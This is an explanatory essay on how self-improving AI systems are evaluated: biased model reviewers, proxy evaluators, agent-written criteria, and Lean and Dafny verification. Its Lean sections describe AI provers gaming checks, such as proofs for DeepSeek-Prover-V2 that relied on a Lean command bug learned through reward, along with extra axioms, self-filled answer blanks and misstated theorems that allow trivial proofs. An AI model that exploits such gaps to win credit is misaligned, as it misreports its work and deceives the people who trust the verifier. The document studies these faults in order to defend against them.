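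The reviewers were biased towards machine-written work. The most accurate one accepted 45% of the papers by people but between 64% and 86% of those by the three machine writers. Giving reviewers credit for rejecting previously accepted work counteracted this bias, and the resulting reviewer accepted about 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of the machine-written ones. The researchers call this reviewer calibrated, but equal acceptance rates are only right if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody had checked whether the generated papers deserved rejection.

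The same system's results on mathematical proofs show how much a grader from the same search can affect the scores. Three model graders marked proofs for 20 Olympiad problems, each out of 7. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, ahead of a human-designed system at 4.07. Leaving out the grader that had evolved alongside the prover removed this lead, with averages of 4.03 and 4.08. That grader agreed with human marks more often than the other two did, so its higher marks for the prover could be right, but 20 problems are too few to tell.

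### Checking evaluators against real outcomes

Some evaluations are reliable but slow. Testing how a charging method wears out a battery takes about four days, and a detailed simulation of a large network can take 11 to 27 hours. A search that proposes hundreds of programs needs a quick substitute, called a proxy. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a proxy to predict how brightly variants of a fluorescent protein glow, then searched for variants with high predictions without updating the proxy. The predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9, because the search had moved to proteins unlike those in the training data.

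In Janus, a language model writes the proxies as short programs, using what it knows about the physics or engineering of the task. The system fits their parameters to real results and keeps the proxies that best identify the top candidates. After a proxy recommends a candidate, the candidate's real evaluation raises or lowers that proxy's influence over similar candidates. A high proxy score only moves a candidate up the queue, and no program can become a parent until it has passed the real evaluation. The system also sends some unranked candidates straight to that evaluation, in case all the proxies are wrong in the same way.

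The researchers compared Janus on five design problems with a search that used only real evaluations. Janus reached 99% of the other search's final improvement with 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average. The reduction ranged from 17% for an optical component to 83% for an inventory problem. When the researchers stopped the proxies from evolving, the final improvement fell by 13% on one problem and 34% on another. The "real" evaluations were simulations, so errors in a simulator would have gone uncorrected.

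In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) instead chose an evaluator by vote. Their system writes programs that control robots. In one task, a robot arm has to move a stack of four cubes between containers without putting a larger cube on a smaller one, which takes at least 15 moves. As with AlphaEvolve's touching cylinders, the search needs a score that gives credit for partial progress.

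A language model wrote eight candidate evaluators, and all of them scored recordings of the same initial program. The model then gave ten separate judgments on which evaluator was best, and the majority choice became the basis for the next eight. After five rounds, the system stopped changing the winning evaluator and used it to search for control programs. The system recorded how often each program completed the task but did not use that rate in the search.

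The final programs succeeded in 97% of trials on the cube task and in every trial on a simulated kitchen task. No program succeeded with an evaluator that the model had written in a single attempt. The frozen evaluator's scores had a correlation with actual success of 0.92 on the cube task and 0.87 on the kitchen task.

So a model can choose a useful evaluator without checking it against outcomes during the search. This was probably easier than usual in these tasks, because the rules were explicit and anyone who knows them can tell what progress looks like. Sygkounas and colleagues also measured success separately, so if the vote had picked a bad evaluator, they would have seen it in the success rate, as they did with the evaluators written in one go. The paper-writing experiment had no separate measure of success.

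### Letting agents write the criteria

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-improving systems assume a reliable metric already exists. Many real applications have no such metric, and people cannot write criteria for every task an agent might attempt, so there is a case for having agents write them.

A fixed criterion can also become too easy. In an experiment with a smaller model, Iacob and colleagues kept one reviewer throughout the search, and the writer ended with all 75 of its test papers accepted. After that, the score could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), a blog post about the Red Queen system, concludes that the evaluation of any self-improving system should improve automatically to keep up with the system's abilities.

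The argument against letting agents write their own evaluators is that an agent can make the same mistake in the program and the test. Suppose an agent believes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. It writes a program that applies this rule and a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year, and the program passes. Writing more programs and tests will not reveal the mistake, because both come from the same belief. A correct program would fail the test, so the search would discard it. Without an outside check, the criterion drifts towards what the agents writing it already do. The reviewers that preferred machine-written papers showed a milder form of this drift, even though they had an outside check.

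One trusted answer, "1900 false", would settle the matter. But an anchor is a test suite for evaluators, and it can have gaps like any other. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift. They add that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but limits them to its own standard, so improving beyond that standard requires an added objective, such as the credit for rejecting generated papers.

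*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much outside feedback helps. Its agent and evaluator improve together on a single task without seeing any benchmark score. The evaluator inspects the results directly, for instance by reading a spreadsheet's cells to check that the totals agree.

| Pass rate | Office workflows | Banking service |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no improvement | 22.3% | 35.1% |
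| Red Queen method without its anchor | 33.7% | 41.2% |
| *Verify by Doing* | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Search with real benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

*Verify by Doing* achieved about 70% of the improvement that the search with real scores did. This is evidence that agents can do much useful checking on their own, at least when the request is clear and they can inspect the results. The comparison is imprecise because the search with real scores used a different search method and could optimise for the scores that the researchers reported.

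The two arguments are compatible if agents write the criteria and something outside the loop decides which criteria to trust. Most current systems work this way. *VeriEvolve* (2026), a paper on evaluators for agents that use tools, reviews several systems with changing criteria and finds that each still checks a new evaluator against an outside benchmark, a formal verifier, an anchor or human judgment. Janus has the strongest outside check because it keeps receiving real results as the search moves into new areas, which a fixed set of old papers cannot provide.

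Changing criteria also make progress hard to measure, since a score can rise because the agent improved or because the evaluator became more lenient. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, recommends saving earlier versions of the system and scoring them again with different evaluators. Suppose the reported score rises from 60% to 75%, and the new scoring runs give these results:

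| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 60% | 72% |
| New agent | 63% | 75% |

The new agent scores only 3 points higher than the old one under either evaluator. The other 12 points come from the change of evaluator. The table cannot show which evaluator is more accurate, so the survey also recommends keeping the evaluators that select updates separate from the outside references used to judge safety.

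## Proofs checked by computer: a complete check of a statement that may be the wrong one

The kind of proof a Gödel machine needs remains impractical for most software, but AI agents now prove hard mathematical theorems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Lean treats a proof as a program. nLab, a mathematics wiki, sums up the idea as "propositions as types, proofs as programs". A type describes what a program takes and returns. A leap-year function, for instance, takes a whole number and returns true or false. Types in Lean can be much more specific than this. Suppose someone has written a function called leap and wants to prove that

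for every year y, leap(y) is true exactly when 4 divides y and either 100 does not divide y or 400 does.

In Lean this statement is a type, and a proof is a program that takes any year y and returns evidence that the two sides agree for y. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepts the program only if it covers every case. A lookup table fails because it would return false for 2404, a leap year it hasn't stored.

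The statement therefore serves as a test suite with infinitely many inputs. If the aim is only to know whether a theorem is true, it doesn't matter which proof an agent finds. An accepted proof can still mislead if the checker has a bug, the proof assumes too much, or the statement doesn't mean what its author intended.

### The kernel and the axioms

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an unproven claim about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the file exploited the kernel's failure to run a check on certain unusual definitions. Another programmer reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version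 of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug in that checker. Using two checkers still made the exploit harder, because the file needed a bug in each to pass.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent if set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause a wrong verdict, so there is also a version in another language, Rust, which is unlikely to be affected by the same bug.

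Breitner (2026), who supervised that work, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports an earlier case that comes close, in which at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in a Lean command that could report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem. A model can learn such a trick during training because it earns a reward, without intending to cheat.

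A proof can also assume too much. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a file that declares the desired theorem as an axiom can then prove it in one line. Mathematicians usually allow three standard axioms. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute estimated that every further axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". A tool called Comparator checks that a submission uses only permitted axioms and proves exactly the required theorem.

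Comparator can't check an answer that the solver supplies. If a task asks whether some claim P is true and leaves a blank for "true" or "false", the solver can fill the blank with P itself. The theorem then reads "P holds exactly when P holds", which is trivial. According to Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package site, every such answer therefore needs a separate check.

### Fermat's last theorem with zero allowed

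Fermat's last theorem says that for n of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches Lean to mathematicians, gives this formal version:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The statement is false, although it looks right. Lean's type of natural numbers, ℕ, includes zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Adding the conditions a > 0, b > 0 and c > 0 repairs it. Lean compiles the false version without an error because it is well-formed.

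If the evaluation tells an agent to prove this version, the agent will always fail and look weaker than it is. If the agent may prove or disprove it, the agent can finish in one line, and a carelessly designed benchmark would then record that it had settled Fermat's last theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model completed a 13-million-line Lean proof of the real theorem in September 2026.

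Other mistakes come from Lean's arithmetic. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type, so subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, and division by zero gives zero. Both conventions make proofs easier to write, but they can change what a statement means.

| Formal statement | In ordinary arithmetic | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| For all natural numbers a and b, (a − b) + b = a | True | False: (2 − 3) + 3 = 3 |
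| For some odd natural number n, the sum of its smaller divisors, minus n, is 0 | An ancient problem: does an odd perfect number exist? | Trivially true: for n = 3, 1 − 3 = 0 |
| For every real number x except 0, x/x = 1 | True | True |
| The same, without "except 0" | True wherever x/x has a value | False: 0/0 = 0 |
| For some real number x, 1/x = 0 | False | Trivially true: 1/0 = 0 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote automatic checks for such faults and ran them on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced mechanical proof of a serious fault, such as a counterexample or a set of conditions that nothing can meet. The versions overlap, so these counts are not error rates.

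A set of conditions that nothing can meet is especially bad, because any conclusion follows from it. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerned a repeating sequence with period N and required that no smaller number also be a period. The formal version seems to have included zero among the smaller numbers. Shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero always counts as a period and no sequence met the requirement.

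### Open problems solved as written

On November 30, 2025, Lean users learned that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved Problem 124 from a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, replied within an hour. He asked that someone who knew the problem confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy", and noted that the statement seemed to have an issue.

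The statement Aristotle proved came from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of problems in Lean. According to the project's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the statement included an extra condition by mistake. Aristotle's proof never used the condition, so the error was harmless. The kernel could not have detected it, because the kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the intended mathematics.

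Formal Conjectures holds 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems, and its maintainers have corrected 291 that did not match the intended mathematics. In nearly half of these, the person writing the formal version had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. In another third, the writer had overlooked how Lean handles something. One definition required a polynomial with "odd coefficients" to have an odd coefficient at every power of x. But Lean treats the coefficients of all powers above the polynomial's highest as zero, which is even. No polynomial could satisfy the definition, so anyone could have "proved" any claim about all such polynomials.

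Some errors were in the source. Erdős Problem 918 asks about an enormous infinite network whose points are coloured so that joined points differ. Every part of a certain size must need at most a certain infinite number of colours. One of the original papers omitted the words "at most", though another included them. Without those words, the condition fails for a part with no lines, which needs only one colour. Visitors to the Erdős problems website noticed this. DeepMind's AlphaProof then found a trivial solution to a stricter draft in which each part had to keep all the lines between its points.

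DeepMind's AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove every statement in the collection, and they mostly find faulty statements. A solution that comes too easily can also warn people that a statement may be wrong. Austin Hatfield claimed that Gemini 3 Flash had solved one of the mathematician Ben Green's open problems, but withdrew the claim in February 2026 after Lean users examined it (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). Hatfield had already wondered how such a small model could have done it.

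### One line of the Riemann hypothesis, and 17 million lines of proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

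This was possible in a day because the statement is short. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces it from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where it takes a single line of code. The line means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but must have one in Lean.

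| What needed checking | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| The one-line statement | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| The definitions behind it, such as riemannZeta | People, through Mathlib's normal review |
| That the proof's final theorem is this statement | Two independent programs |
| The 17 million lines of proof | Lean's kernel and several other checkers |

People had to read only the first two rows, and they had read them before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the theory behind the statement to Mathlib. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed the statement to fit the proof.

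The work in the last two rows needed a powerful computer but no mathematical judgment. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports that nanoda checked the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64. The con-leche version that came with Lean gave no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the source could interfere with them, a protection that GenProg's set-up for PHP had lacked.

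The arrangement works less well for a statement that needs new definitions. For example, Mathlib lacks many of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, and Xena reports that a proposed formal statement of it depends on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. Someone has to read those lines before a proof of the statement can count as a proof of the conjecture.

Xena also warns that Lean code published with a paper may not state the paper's theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof"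 would have been misled.

Even when the Lean theorem matches the written one, the proofs may differ. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to turn a short proof into Lean. The proof wrongly factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the stronger estimate has to check the paper's argument for it.

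### Statements that AI wrote

Most new contributions to Formal Conjectures now come from people using AI tools, though a person with the relevant expertise has to review each one. A participant in another Zulip Chat Archive (2026) discussion recalled many one-off submissions from people who had used AI "blindly", but thought the results had become much better. The project has not published separate error rates for statements written by people and by AI.

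An audit of 100 statements from the collection's first frozen version found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of those were still valid problems of equal or greater difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could have given a prover undeserved credit.

AI can help with the review too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) had two AI reviewers examine each of 200 Lean statements of research problems. One compared the statement with its source clause by clause, and the other looked for an easy proof or disproof. After up to two rounds of repairs, 139 statements passed both reviews, and the other 61 had only minor flaws. Fifty problems with known solutions also had a Lean proof of the expected answer. Such a proof is stronger evidence than the reviews, because two models can misread a source in the same way.

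A harder case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean, using definitions from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 lines of those definitions determine what the theorem means. They include the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, 26 exceptional entries in the list, which Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked. In Xena's view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it.

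This argument is partly right. If a wrong definition had removed a real group from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof would exist. But the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so a definition that added extra groups to the list would make it easier to prove. A proof is therefore good evidence that no groups are missing, but almost no evidence that none have been added. Ruling out extra groups would take a person who knows the groups, or a set of small theorems about each definition.

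Formal Conjectures uses small theorems in this way, and more than a third of its statements (2,752 of 7,559) test or support definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

### Verified programs with weak specifications

The same kind of proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. In Dafny, a language built for this, a programmer writes a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output. A verifier then tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition.

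*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written specification for a Java method that changes the case of letters and returns symbols such as + unchanged. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into Q would satisfy it. The precondition excludes + and ~, which the method is supposed to handle. The verifier accepted both this specification and an empty one.

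Weak postconditions seem to be common. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a system that generates verified Dafny programs, reports that the specifications were often too weak, especially in their postconditions. Specifications written by people have the same problem. *MutDafny* (2025) cites a study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some of them due to incorrect or incomplete specifications.

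One way to measure a specification's strength is to try wrong answers on it. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model takes a correct input and output, proposes plausible wrong outputs, and counts the share that the specification rejects. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every item. For the list 3, 7, 5, the correct output is 7. If the wrong outputs are 0, 3, 6 and 8, the specification rejects the first three but accepts 8, scoring 75%. Also requiring the result to be in the list raises the score to 100%.

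This score depends on which wrong outputs the model proposes. If the model had not proposed 8, the weak specification would also have scored 100%. A specification that rejected everything would get full marks too, so a second test must check that correct outputs still pass. *Intent Formalization* (2026) stresses that the wrong outputs should resemble real mistakes made by people and AI systems. It gives an example of a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong, but in which automated measures revealed a gap.

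Another method changes the program and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. This method can count a verifier failure as evidence that the specification is strong. In the Java example, the empty specification scored 0.09 instead of zero because the verifier could not complete an unrelated check on one of the altered programs. *DafnyCert* (2026) tries to distinguish verifier failures from strong specifications by looking for proof that a specification is weak as well as proof that it is strong.

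Writing a full specification can take nearly as much thought as writing the program. The specification for the leap-year function repeats the Gregorian rule. The one for a sorting program has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, as well as be in the right order, or GenProg's empty list would satisfy it. A full specification for a C compiler would have to define the meaning of every construct in C and also cover invalid programs and speed, which the tests for Claude's compiler left out.

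*Intent Formalization* suggests having the model do more of the writing and asking the user about examples. The model proposes programs and tests, the user approves or rejects the tests, and each answer eliminates some of the programs. For the payroll company, the question might be whether 1900 is a leap year. The user can answer without reading formal code, but only if the model proposes a test that raises the question.
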